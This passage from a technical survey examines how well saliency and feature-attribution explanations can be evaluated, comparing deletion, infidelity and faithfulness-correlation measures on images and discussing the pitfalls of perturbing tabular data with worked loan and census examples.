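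*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers and defines the change in the map as one minus the absolute value of the correlation. A map that turns into its exact opposite therefore counts as unchanged, so the problem with signs recurs.

Some methods are almost certain to pass. To explain a network that recognises birds and aircraft, *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) uses the same terms that the network adds up to get a class score, so scrambling the stored class prototypes was very likely to change the explanations. It reduced the accuracy on birds from 92.0% to 1.5% and the rank correlation between explanations from 1 to 0.

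A more useful revision is to add controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, scrambled the weights with five random seeds. It compared the trained model's map with the random models' maps, and also compared the random models' maps with one another and both kinds of map with the input. These controls show how much similarity arises without any learning, such as the 0.424 that Sundararajan and Taly found on MNIST. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both did fairly well in these tests.

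*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a general statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found signs of brain activity related to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper reports similar false findings from a language model with random weights, in which some internal values appeared to track whether film reviews were positive. It proposes running the whole analysis on randomised networks as well, and accepting a finding about the trained network only if it stands out from the results for the randomised ones.

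The tester can choose the comparison to suit the question, for example by scrambling a single block of layers or using a partly trained network. The researchers who applied the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal values, found that it removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. They still call the test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same trained network equally well, and all of them may differ from what a random network produces.

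## Whether the image tests agree with one another and with known answers

Tests that delete pixels and tests that scramble weights can rank the same saliency methods in opposite orders, as the results for guided backpropagation showed. This is not very surprising, because one kind of test alters the image and the other alters the network. But tests that all remove pixels and record the output often disagree too. To find out how far to trust these tests, researchers have compared their results and run them on explanations they already knew to be correct.

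### Three measures that use the sizes of attributions

Three related measures use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order, whereas the deletion and insertion areas use only the order. In the formulas below, $f$ is the model's output, $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in the set $S$ replaced.

The faithfulness estimate comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. The tester replaces one feature at a time and computes a correlation over the features:

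$$\text{faithfulness estimate} = \operatorname*{corr}_{i}\big(\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus \{i\}})\big)$$

It is high if the features with larger attributions cause larger drops in the output.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, replace random sets of $n$ features instead:

$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \operatorname*{corr}_{|S| = n}\Big(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

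The faithfulness correlation is high if sets of features with a larger total attribution cause larger drops in the model's output when they are removed. There are too many sets to test them all, so the tester draws a sample, and Bhatt and colleagues concede that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaces the correlation with an error:

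$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. Infidelity is the average squared error in predicting the change in output from the attributions, so 0 is perfect.

These measures can disagree even on the four-patch image from the deletion example, where removing each patch lowers the model's score by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 respectively. One map below assigns each patch twice its true drop, and the other assigns nearly all the importance to the first patch. To compute infidelity, the tester replaces one patch at a time, coding each patch as 1 when present and 0 when replaced.

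| Measure | Map with 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0 | Map with 0.97, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (low is good) | 0.3375 | 0.3375 | Neither |
| Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | 1.00 | 0.84 | The first |
| Infidelity (low is good) | 0.088 | 0.077 | The second |

These calculations are all correct. The deletion area does not depend on the sizes of the saliency scores, the correlation is unaffected by a common scale factor, and infidelity penalises errors in both size and scale.

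Sometimes no map can get a perfect score. For the dog whose class score stays at 1.0 as long as one ear is visible, removing any single patch changes nothing, so the faithfulness estimate is undefined. If the tester removes every possible pair of patches in turn, only removing both ears lowers the score. The best possible map gives the ears equal credit and the background none, and its faithfulness correlation is 0.77.

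### How consistent the scores are from image to image

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed their method from psychological testing, where a good test should give similar results whoever administers it. They used images in place of examiners, ranking the saliency methods separately on each image. If a measure is reliable, these rankings should be similar across images.

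The experiments used one convolutional network, with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and all 10,000 test images. The saliency methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. A Sobel edge filter served as a control. The measures were the faithfulness estimate and the AOPC for both deletion orders, with up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels removed. Removing pixels meant replacing them with either the mean colour or random colours.

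Krippendorff's $\alpha$ summarises how well the rankings agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, so an $\alpha$ of 1 means identical rankings on every image and 0 means random ones. Researchers often treat values under 0.65 as unreliable. The table gives $\alpha$ for the four saliency methods without the edge filter, with 100 pixels removed for the AOPC.

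| Measure | Mean colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest value in any setting was 0.48, with the edge filter included. That filter is easy to rank consistently because it usually comes near one end of the ranking.

The measures also agreed poorly with one another. Across the test images, the rank correlation between the faithfulness estimate and the AOPC with deletion in most-relevant-first order ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the plain gradient. Even when the deletion order was the same and only the replacement value differed, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.77.

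AOPC values from the two deletion orders should be negatively correlated if both tests measure the same quality, because a high value is good when the most relevant pixels are deleted first and bad when the least relevant are deleted first. Tomsett and colleagues reported only positive correlations, up to 0.77 for SHAP. If they correlated the raw values, as their definitions suggest, this is probably because the class score of some images drops easily whichever pixels are deleted, which raises both values.

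Averaged over all images, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave nearly opposite rankings of the methods. With most relevant first, gradient × input did best when pixels were replaced with the mean colour, and SHAP did best with random colours. With least relevant first, the edge filter and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient × input did worst. Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons. Edge-like maps rank flat areas lowest, and painting over a flat area removes little information. Gradient × input and SHAP are signed, so removing their lowest-ranked pixels should raise the network's score, but the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, where its score could barely rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both methods did better than a random order.

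These results are strong evidence against using such a score to choose between maps of a single image. They are weaker evidence against comparing methods by their average scores, because $\alpha$ can also be low when the best method varies from image to image or when the methods are about equally good. The AOPC averages over 10,000 images also had very narrow confidence intervals. Tomsett and colleagues stress that one network on one task can only illustrate that the measures may be unreliable.

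Even high agreement would not have shown that the tests measure faithfulness. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reuses two of these checks, notes that a reliable measure is not necessarily valid. For example, a measure that ranked the edge filter first on every image would be perfectly reliable but not valid.

### How rankings shift with the measure

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger comparison, called LATEC. It covers 17 explanation methods and 20 measures on nine datasets of photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, with three networks for each dataset. That makes 7,560 combinations, each with 50 inputs. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness, and the others concern how stable an explanation is under small changes to the input or how simple it is.

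The table shows how five methods ranked on images, from 1 (best) to 17. Occlusion is the sliding-window method from the *RISE* comparison. DeepLIFT SHAP approximates Shapley values by comparing each neuron's activity with its activity on reference inputs. Raw attention uses a transformer's attention weights as the map, and LRP attention filters these weights with relevance scores.

| Measure | Occlusion | LIME | DeepLIFT SHAP | Raw attention | LRP attention |
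|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 2 | 14 | 5 | 15 | 16 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 3 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Infidelity | 14 | 16 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Deletion | 15 | 17 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Insertion | 12 | 17 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| ROAD | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |

A researcher could make occlusion look good by reporting only the first two rows, or bad by reporting only the next three. Klein and colleagues tested whether each method's ranks varied less than random ranks would, and occlusion's faithfulness ranks on images never varied significantly less. With only 11 ranks per test, this doesn't show that the ranks were random, but it does show that one can conclude little from one or two of them.

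Some of the shifts can be explained. Occlusion covers blocks of 50 by 50 pixels, so it cannot show which pixels within a block matter. It ranked third in a test that also removes regions, but 16th in the pixel-flipping test, which removes pixels in much smaller groups. Some measures also form groups that tend to agree. Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion are one such group, and the faithfulness estimate and faithfulness correlation are another, while ROAD was negatively correlated with several of these measures. Agreement among three measures from one group can therefore look like independent confirmation even though they are nearly the same test.

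The way LATEC prepares the maps probably adds to the disagreement. Klein and colleagues keep only positive attributions and rescale each map. A rescaled map no longer predicts how much the output will change, but infidelity tests that prediction.

LIME's poor ranks have a simpler explanation. LATEC fits LIME's linear model to just ten altered images, too few to estimate accurately the importance of the nearly 200 patches in each photograph. LIME came last in five of the 11 faithfulness measures and no better than ninth in any. The measures therefore seem to separate very bad maps from the rest, even though they rank the better ones differently.

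Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures, ranking the methods under each one, and reporting the spread of the ranks along with the average. Reporting the spread is clearly an improvement, but the average is more doubtful because a family of three related measures is counted three times. They say expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, is consistently among the best methods. On point clouds, however, its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14, which is no better than the middle.

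### Trying the measures on correct explanations

Agreement between measures can't show that they are right, so Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested them on a transparent model. They trained decision trees on 50,000 synthetic images of 128 by 128 pixels, treating every pixel as a separate feature. For each of 2,000 further images, they marked the pixels used along the tree's path to its prediction and weighted each by how well the split on that pixel had sorted the training images. They regarded the result as a perfect explanation, so the three correlation and deletion scores should be 1 and infidelity should be 0. Testing measures on transparent models has been more fruitful for tabular data, to which such models are well suited.

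One set of images had plain black backgrounds, and the other had textured backgrounds, where replacing a pixel is more likely to produce an off-distribution input.

| Measure | Expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (AOPC) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

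Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these measures are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They blame off-distribution inputs for the worse results on textured backgrounds, although the AOPC did not get worse there. The infidelity results are especially bad, and one image's score of nearly 48 billion accounts for more than a quarter of the average.

But the expected values are questionable. The correct order for the four-patch image has an AOPC of only 0.62, because the measure depends on how much output there is to lose. The best possible faithfulness correlation in the dog example is 0.77, because the two ears act together, as do the splits along a tree's path. We can also read from the tree which pixels it used, but not how much each one changed the output. The weights are one reasonable choice, and they are not in the units that infidelity requires. As with the diabetes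 tree, a new value on the same side of a threshold has no effect, and painting a black background pixel black changes nothing.

The experiment therefore refutes one common reading of these scores, that a low score proves an explanation wrong. One counterexample is enough to do this, whatever the type of model. The experiment doesn't show that the measures misrank explanations, because Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored only the correct ones. A measure that gave the correct explanation 0.3 and every incorrect one 0.1 would still be useful. The numbers also don't carry over to deep networks. A tree uses isolated pixels from all over the image, while a convolutional network responds to local patterns and may react quite differently to one changed pixel. Tomsett and colleagues had also tried making correct maps with very simple models, and found that the results did not indicate how the measures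 behaved on more complex ones.

The synthetic images have a known answer of their own, since the label depends only on how many circles, squares and crosses an image contains:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2} n_{\text{circles}}\big) + \tfrac{1}{4}\sin\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2} n_{\text{squares}}\big) + \tfrac{1}{6}\sin\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2} n_{\text{crosses}}\big)$$

A map that outlines the shapes describes how the labels arose, but it could still misdescribe a model trained on these images. The tree on black backgrounds, for example, was wrong by 0.265 on average, for labels between −0.92 and 0.92, so it had learned the rule only roughly. Synthetic objects with removable parts, which *Keeping Parts Honest* mentions as another kind of benchmark, come closer to testing whether a map is faithful to the model, because the tester can remove a part and see how much it mattered to the model.

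The network in that paper is itself a deep network with known explanations, which are the terms it adds up to get a class score. It processes each part of an object without access to the others and then processes the parts in pairs, so the contribution of each part or pair is known exactly. These contributions predicted the effect of removing a part with a rank correlation of 0.94. The correlation was at most 0.34 for competing part-based networks, whose explanations credit a part with evidence that partly comes from elsewhere in the image. So removal can separate good explanations from bad ones on a deep network. This is a favourable case, though, because the design limits how parts can interact, and ordinary networks have no such limits.

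### Different claims or bad measures

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that we should expect the measures to disagree, because they test different claims about the model. Attributions can be read as predictions of how far the output will move, which infidelity and the faithfulness correlation test. They can also be read as claims that the prediction depends on the top features, which deletion tests, or that the top features are enough to support it, which insertion tests. The map that ranked one of the dog's ears first and the other last did well on insertion because one ear is enough to support the prediction, and badly on deletion because the prediction doesn't depend on that particular ear.

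The paper rewrites eight measures in a common form with three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. It proves that infidelity and two measures resembling one-step insertion and deletion can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. On this account, the measures assess different quantities, so improving them won't make them agree, and the tester has to justify a choice by what the explanation is for.

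An older proof by Yeh and colleagues supports this view. It shows that the best explanation under infidelity depends on how the tester alters the input. If the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the best explanation multiplied by the input is occlusion. If the tester removes random sets of features with certain weights, that product is the Shapley value. The choice of alterations therefore largely determines which method scores best.

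The paper's main example concerns American lenders, who must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. Shapley values correctly rank the factors by their share of the total, but ranking them by how much correcting each one would lower the score shows what the applicant could most usefully check.

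This argument explains well why deletion, insertion and infidelity disagree, but it doesn't justify every result. Adding noise to a Grad-CAM map does not make any claim about the network more accurate, yet in the tests by Zheng and colleagues, ordinary removal ranked the noisy maps above the clean ones. The argument also doesn't justify using an infidelity average that one image can dominate. To check whether a measure is unreliable or just tests a different claim, one can keep the claim fixed and change something that shouldn't matter. If the ranking reverses, the measure is bad for that purpose, even if the claim suits the user.

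The paper leaves open whether the choice of replacement value is part of the claim being tested or part of the measurement. In a photograph, mean colour and random colours are both meant to make a pixel uninformative, so the different winners that Tomsett and colleagues got from them look like measurement error. For the refused applicant, the replacement can change the question. Substituting the values of someone who barely qualified shows where the application fell short of approval, while substituting those of a very strong applicant shows how it differs from an excellent one. The paper favours the first for these notices because they are meant to explain why the lender did not approve the loan.

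## Why removing a column differs from removing a patch of pixels

A tester who removes a patch of an image has to choose whether to black it out, blur it or inpaint it. Removing a column from a table requires a similar choice, but it also raises several problems that don't arise with pixels.

### A loan applicant with three columns

A lender records each applicant's monthly income, monthly debt payments and the ratio of debt payments to income. One applicant has an income of 3,000 and debt payments of 1,500, so the ratio is 0.5. The lender's model is a decision tree with one split, which predicts a default risk of 0.8 if the ratio exceeds 0.4 and 0.2 otherwise. The model predicts 0.8 for this applicant, and a faithful attribution gives all the credit to the ratio.

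The tester first "removes" income by replacing it with 5,000. The risk stays at 0.8, which is correct in that the tree doesn't use the income column. But the new row is impossible, because payments of 1,500 on an income of 5,000 give a ratio of 0.3, and the ratio column still contains 0.5. Someone who earned 5,000 and had these debts would get a risk of 0.2, so the test would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the applicant's income doesn't affect the risk.

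Next, the tester replaces the ratio. A value of 0.35 cuts the risk by 0.6, but a value of 0.42 changes nothing, even though the ratio is the only column the tree uses.

Testing more applicants doesn't solve this if they all get the same replacement value. If that value is the column mean, and the mean is 0.42, every high-risk applicant stays at 0.8 and every low-risk applicant jumps to 0.8. The ratio then seems irrelevant for the first group and decisive for the second. Drawing the replacement from other applicants' rows avoids depending on one number, but it makes the result depend on who else applied. The average fall for a high-risk applicant is then 0.6 times the share of applicants with a ratio of 0.4 or less. If that share is 70%, the fall is 0.42, and if it is 20%, the fall is 0.12.

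### A blank cell is not neutral

The tester could also leave the cell blank. As Velmurugan and colleagues explain, a model may then fill in a value of its own or treat the gap as some improbable value, such as infinity. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation of a popular machine-learning library, describes what its trees do. If a column had no gaps in the training data, a blank goes down the branch that received more training cases. For the loan applicant, there are several possible results:

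| Entry in the ratio column | Risk |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Blank, when most training applicants had a ratio of 0.4 or less | 0.2 |
| Blank, when most training applicants had a ratio above 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Blank, which the model reads as infinity | 0.8 |

A contributor to a GitHub discussion points out that sending missing values down the larger branch of a decision tree amounts to filling them in from the cases in that branch, and may bias predictions towards the larger class.

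If the column had missing values in training, a scikit-learn tree learns which branch to send them down, and it can also split on whether the value is missing. If applicants who left their income blank defaulted more often, a blank becomes evidence of risk, and deleting an applicant's income adds information instead of removing it.

Neither zero nor a blank is a neutral replacement for a value in a table. A zero under debt payments means that the applicant has no debts, which counts strongly in their favor with a lender. The column mean is less extreme, but if an applicant's income is already average, replacing it with the mean changes nothing, however much the model relies on income.

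### Units, scales and codes

All the pixels in an image use the same scale, so a tester can alter each by the same amount. In the loan table, adding 0.1 is a large change to the ratio but a trivial one to the income. This difference in scale affects measures such as infidelity, which subtract a random change from the whole input.

The usual remedy is to measure each column in standard deviations from its mean. This makes typical values comparable across columns, but it can still produce impossible values when a column is skewed. If most people have small savings and a few have fortunes, one standard deviation below the mean may be a negative amount.

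How a column is coded can also change its attribution. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earns over $50,000. Patel then kept the model fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten age bands. With three bands of equal width, every age below 41.3 became 29.2.

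Across the six ways of forming the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8 to 5.8% of 120 people. Patel ran SHAP repeatedly on the unaltered data to judge what counted as a large change in an attribution. By that standard, 45 to 94% of the people had a large change in the SHAP attribution for age while their predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of the columns barely changed, so a deletion test, which uses only the ranking, would probably miss most of these changes. A measure that uses the sizes of the attributions could be affected more.

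### No occupation, two occupations or a blend

The trees in scikit-learn don't accept categories, so practitioners usually convert them to numbers first, often with one-hot encoding. Suppose 40% of applicants are clerks, 35% are nurses and 25% are drivers. With one column for each job, a clerk is encoded as (1, 0, 0).

Replacing the first column with 0 gives (0, 0, 0), a person with no occupation. Replacing the third with 1 gives (1, 0, 1), someone who is both a clerk and a driver. Replacing all three with their means gives (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), a blend of all three occupations. A linear model or neural network calculates with these fractions, but a tree normally splits a 0/1 column at 0.5. All three fractions are below that, so the tree's output is the same as for a person with no occupation.

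Explanation methods that perturb the input can make these rows too. Patel notes that LIME's version for tables produces people with two occupations or none if it receives one-hot columns. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives a similar warning about SHAP. Captum, a library of attribution methods, replaces every number separately by default, but users can group columns so that they change together, according to its *Feature Ablation* documentation. Grouping the occupation columns is sensible, but the group still needs replacement values, and filling it with zeros still leaves a person with no occupation, while filling it with column means still produces the blend.

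Averaging causes a different problem when a single column stores categories as number codes. If clerk is 1, nurse is 2 and driver is 3, the average of clerk and driver is 2, the code for nurse. The average over all applicants is 1.85, which matches no occupation. Patel notes that if the model's first step is one-hot encoding, a fractional code becomes all zeros, and therefore gave SHAP 40 real rows to draw replacement values from instead of averaged ones. Software can't always recognise such codes. For example, shapiq, a library for computing Shapley values, treats a column of numbers as numerical unless the user declares it categorical.

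The cleanest solution is to alter the category before encoding it. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* writes the whole model as

$$f(x) = g(T(x))$$

where $x$ is the original row, $T$ is the encoding step and $g$ is the trained model. If the tester changes "clerk" to "driver" in $x$, the encoder produces (0, 0, 1), which is a valid row of the occupation columns. Patel does something similar with LIME, which then draws a replacement occupation according to how common each one is. Patel calls this "a mitigation and not a solution", because the new occupation may not fit the rest of the row. It is also a substitution and not a removal, since there is no neutral occupation to put in.

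One-hot columns can also undermine a retraining test. If the tester removes only the clerk column from all the data, a new model can still identify the clerks as the people with zeros in both other columns. Its accuracy may not fall, even if the original model relied heavily on the clerk column.

### Few columns make coarse curves

Even the small images in CIFAR-10 have 1,024 pixels, while the six datasets that Velmurugan and colleagues used in 2021 had 8 to 104 columns. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) used 32 datasets with 4 to 1,776 columns and an average of about 93.

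With three columns, a deletion curve has only three steps. In the loan example, if the replacement for the ratio is 0.35, the area under the curve depends only on where the attribution ranks the ratio. The area is 0.3 if the ratio comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.7 if it comes last. A random ranking therefore gets the best possible score one time in three. If the replacement is 0.42, every ranking scores 0.8. An average over many applicants can still show whether a method beats a random ranking, but we can learn very little from one applicant's score.

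One-hot encoding makes the curve look finer than it is. Patel's data has 12 columns before encoding and 106 after, and occupation alone accounts for 15 of the 106. Removing "10% of the features" from the encoded table could therefore mean removing most of the occupation columns and nothing else. Each person also has a 0 in all but eight of the one-hot columns, so replacing columns with 0 leaves most of the row unchanged.

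### Flat stretches between thresholds

As the diabetes tree showed, replacing a column's value can leave a tree's output unchanged even if the tree uses that column. A small change to a value can also affect the output more than a large one. In the loan example, moving the ratio from 0.401 to 0.399 changes the risk by 0.6, but moving it from 0.9 to 0.41 has no effect.

An ensemble has more thresholds than a single tree, so its steps are usually smaller, but it can still have long flat stretches. For house prices, Velmurugan and colleagues trained a boosted ensemble of 100 trees with one split each. Its output can change at no more than 100 thresholds, spread over 13 columns, so a small change to one column could easily cross none of them.

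### Outputs without a natural floor

A deletion curve for a classifier has a clear direction and a limit, because a class probability can't fall below 0. The curve for a regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a price, has neither. Suppose the model predicts a price of 300,000 for a house. Replacing the floor area with the column mean lowers the prediction to 250,000, and then replacing the location raises it to 310,000. Both replacements changed the prediction, but it ends up close to where it started. The area under the curve would mostly reflect how expensive the house was.

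Recording the absolute change solves the problem of direction, but the result still depends on the units. Percentage changes have no units, but they inflate changes to small predictions. If a model of bicycle rentals raises its prediction from 2 to 4, the increase is 100%, while an increase from 200 to 202 is 1%.

Classifiers can have the opposite problem in a retraining test, because the floor on their accuracy may be too high. In Patel's census data, about 24% of people earn more than $50,000, so a model that ignores every column and always predicts the lower bracket is right about 76% of the time. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) ran a retraining test on a version of the same data with a model that was 81.5% accurate before any columns were removed. Removing columns according to even a perfect ranking could therefore lower the accuracy by only about five or six points.

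### Absurd rows that look ordinary

A black square in a photograph is easy to see, but an impossible row in a table can look normal. If a row has an income of 5,000, debt payments of 1,500 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5, a person has to know how the lender calculates the ratio to notice the error. A tester can write a check for a known formula, but listing every unlikely combination of age, occupation, education and working hours is much harder. A test may also create thousands of altered rows that nobody reads.

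A tree's output doesn't show that a row is impossible either. Each possible output comes from a group of training cases, so an impossible row gets the same kind of output as a real one. The loan tree returns 0.2 or 0.8 for any ratio, including −7.

This tree uses only the ratio, so the mismatch with income doesn't affect its output. A model that uses both columns could change its output in response to a combination that never occurred in training, and the tester might mistake that change for evidence that income matters. The tester decides separately whether the replacement should preserve the links between columns.

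### Which obstacles images share

The most basic obstacle, choosing a replacement value, applies to both images and tabular data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that this choice strongly affects how deletion and insertion tests rank attribution methods on images. Most of the other obstacles are weaker or absent on images.

| Obstacle | Does it exist for images? |
|---|---|
| No neutral replacement value | Yes |
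| Different units and scales | Hardly, since pixels share one scale |
| Impossible categories | No |
| Few features | Only if the tester uses a few large patches |
| Output flat between thresholds | Rarely, since most image models are neural networks |
| No natural floor | Yes, if the network predicts a quantity, such as a child's age from an X-ray |
| Absurd inputs that look ordinary | Partly, since holes are visible but good inpainting may not be |

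The flat stretches come from the tree models that people often use on tables, not from the tables themselves. A neural network trained on the loan data could respond smoothly to the ratio. Impossible categories are a problem of the data, so they affect neural networks too.

Blur and the neighbour averages in ROAD can produce a plausible value for a missing pixel because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Neighbouring columns in a table have no such relation, and their order is usually arbitrary, so averaging the applicant's income with the debt payments would not give a sensible estimate of either.

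### What a review of 65 studies found

*Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024), written by the 2021 team and two others, reviews how people test explanations on tables. The search covered papers published up to 6 February 2023 and returned 11,884 results. The review kept 65 studies of explanations for single predictions, including some on time series.

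As in 2021, they prefer perturbation to other ways of testing internal fidelity, this time because it is the most practical in real-world settings. But they warn that the scale and type of perturbation affect the results, so a score may reflect the test's settings more than the quality of the explanation.

The evidence for this warning is fairly thin. The review cites 13 studies that used perturbation to test internal fidelity, but the warning is based on two of them, one on predictions of sewer overflows and one on classifying time series from shipping. The review doesn't report how much their results changed. The loan example shows that the effect can be total in a simple case, but not how large it usually is on real data.

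A second finding has somewhat broader support. Citing six studies, the review concludes that internal fidelity depends on every part of the technical pipeline, which would include the data, the model and the explanation method. A good score for LIME on one lender's random forest is therefore weak evidence about LIME on another lender's neural network. The review says researchers need to test explanations in the full setting where people will use them, but that this may not be possible in practice.

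Most tests treat LIME and SHAP as if they measured the same thing. LIME estimates how important a column is to the model near one case, while SHAP estimates how far the column moves the prediction from the average. A test that suits one method may therefore misjudge the other.

### Software that expects an image

Some of the standard software is designed for images. To run Selectivity, a version of the deletion test, on their 32 tables, Pereira and colleagues used Quantus, a library of tests for explanations. The Quantus documentation restricts this test to images, so they converted each row into a four-dimensional tensor, the format that neural networks use for batches of images, with each column taking the place of a pixel.

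The conversion itself does no harm because the numbers stay the same, but the default settings are a bigger risk. By default, Selectivity replaces patches of size 8 with "black". A patch of neighbouring columns is an arbitrary group, and no column has a value that means black. Quantus calculates "black", "white" and "mean" from an array that its documentation describes as an image. The mean of an image's pixels is a reasonable colour, but the mean of the loan applicant's row is about 1,500, which would be an absurd value for a column that holds a ratio. Pereira and colleagues put the numerical columns on a common scale first, which reduces this problem.

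They might have avoided the conversion by using Pixel-Flipping, another Quantus test, which does much the same thing one feature at a time. Its documentation lists tables among the data it supports, but its default replacement is still "black". The documentation for both tests lists only PyTorch and TensorFlow models, which are usually neural networks, so someone with a random forest may need to write extra code to connect it.

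MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, makes similar assumptions. Its code for one faithfulness test calculates the number of steps from the number of pixels, and the replacement methods it describes are a constant value and Gaussian blur.

Capital One's *Module ablation.baseline*, which is designed for tables, converts between category codes and one-hot columns. It lists eleven replacement schemes, including the column mean, the median and values based on the nearest neighbours. Testers therefore don't have to treat a row as an image, but they still have to choose among the eleven schemes.

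### What is easier with a table

Unlike a single pixel, which means almost nothing to a person, a column often has a meaning of its own. Pereira and colleagues note that a tester can alter a column directly, without having to decide which pixels form an object. The tester can then choose a replacement value that answers a useful question. For example, changing the ratio from 0.5 to 0.35 shows how the model would rate the applicant with smaller debts, provided that the tester also changes the debt payments to 1,050.

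Small models also take little compute to run. According to the scikit-learn documentation, the prediction time of a balanced tree grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training cases, so a tree trained on Patel's 32,561 rows would need about 15 comparisons per prediction. A tester can therefore try hundreds of replacement values for a column instead of relying on one. Doing this with the loan tree would quickly reveal the threshold at 0.4.

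With few columns, the tester can also try every subset. Patel's 12 original columns have 4,096 subsets. An image divided into 49 patches has about 560 trillion, so the tester can only test a sample of them or remove the patches in a single order.

Retraining is also much more practical for tables than for images. *AGOP-IxG* trained a model from scratch at each of five levels of removal, for each attribution method, on two tables with 36,177 and 24,000 training rows. Pereira and colleagues tried 30 settings for each of three types of model on every dataset, for a total of nearly 2,900 training runs. They did the whole study on one machine with a 14-core processor and 16 gigabytes of memory. The ROAR experiments on images involved a similar number of networks but needed far more computation.

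Computing the explanations can take longer than running the tests. Patel needed about 2.5 seconds for each SHAP explanation and explained the predictions for only 120 of the 16,281 people in the test data, because covering everyone, with nine versions of the age column and three repeats, would have taken too long.

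## Whether replacement values should respect correlations between columns

As the loan example showed, changing only an applicant's income can create an impossible row. A tester can avoid such rows by using only replacement values that fit the rest of the row. But with debt payments of 1,500 and a ratio of 0.5, the only income that fits is 3,000, which is the original value. The same happens with the ratio, the only column the decision tree uses, because the income and the payments determine it. The predicted risk stays at 0.8 whichever single column the tester replaces, so the test can't show which one the tree used.

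Independent replacement draws new values from the whole table and ignores the columns that stay. Conditional replacement draws only from values that fit them. (Many papers call the first "marginal", "interventional" or "off-manifold", and the second "observational" or "on-manifold".) If $S$ is the set of columns the tester keeps, $x_S$ their values in this row and $X_{\bar S}$ the values drawn for the others, the average outputs of the model $f$ are

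$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Sarpong and Commey note that explanations based on the two averages agree only when the columns are independent of one another, which is rare in real tables.

### Two columns with a correlation of 0.9

Suppose a table has two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The model is $f = x_1$, so its output does not depend on $x_2$. The row to explain is (2, 2).

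The average replacement for $x_1$ is 0 if the tester removes it independently and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 if the tester removes it conditionally, because a row with a high $x_2$ usually has a high $x_1$ too.

| Columns removed | Output, independent | Output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1.8 |
| $x_2$ | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

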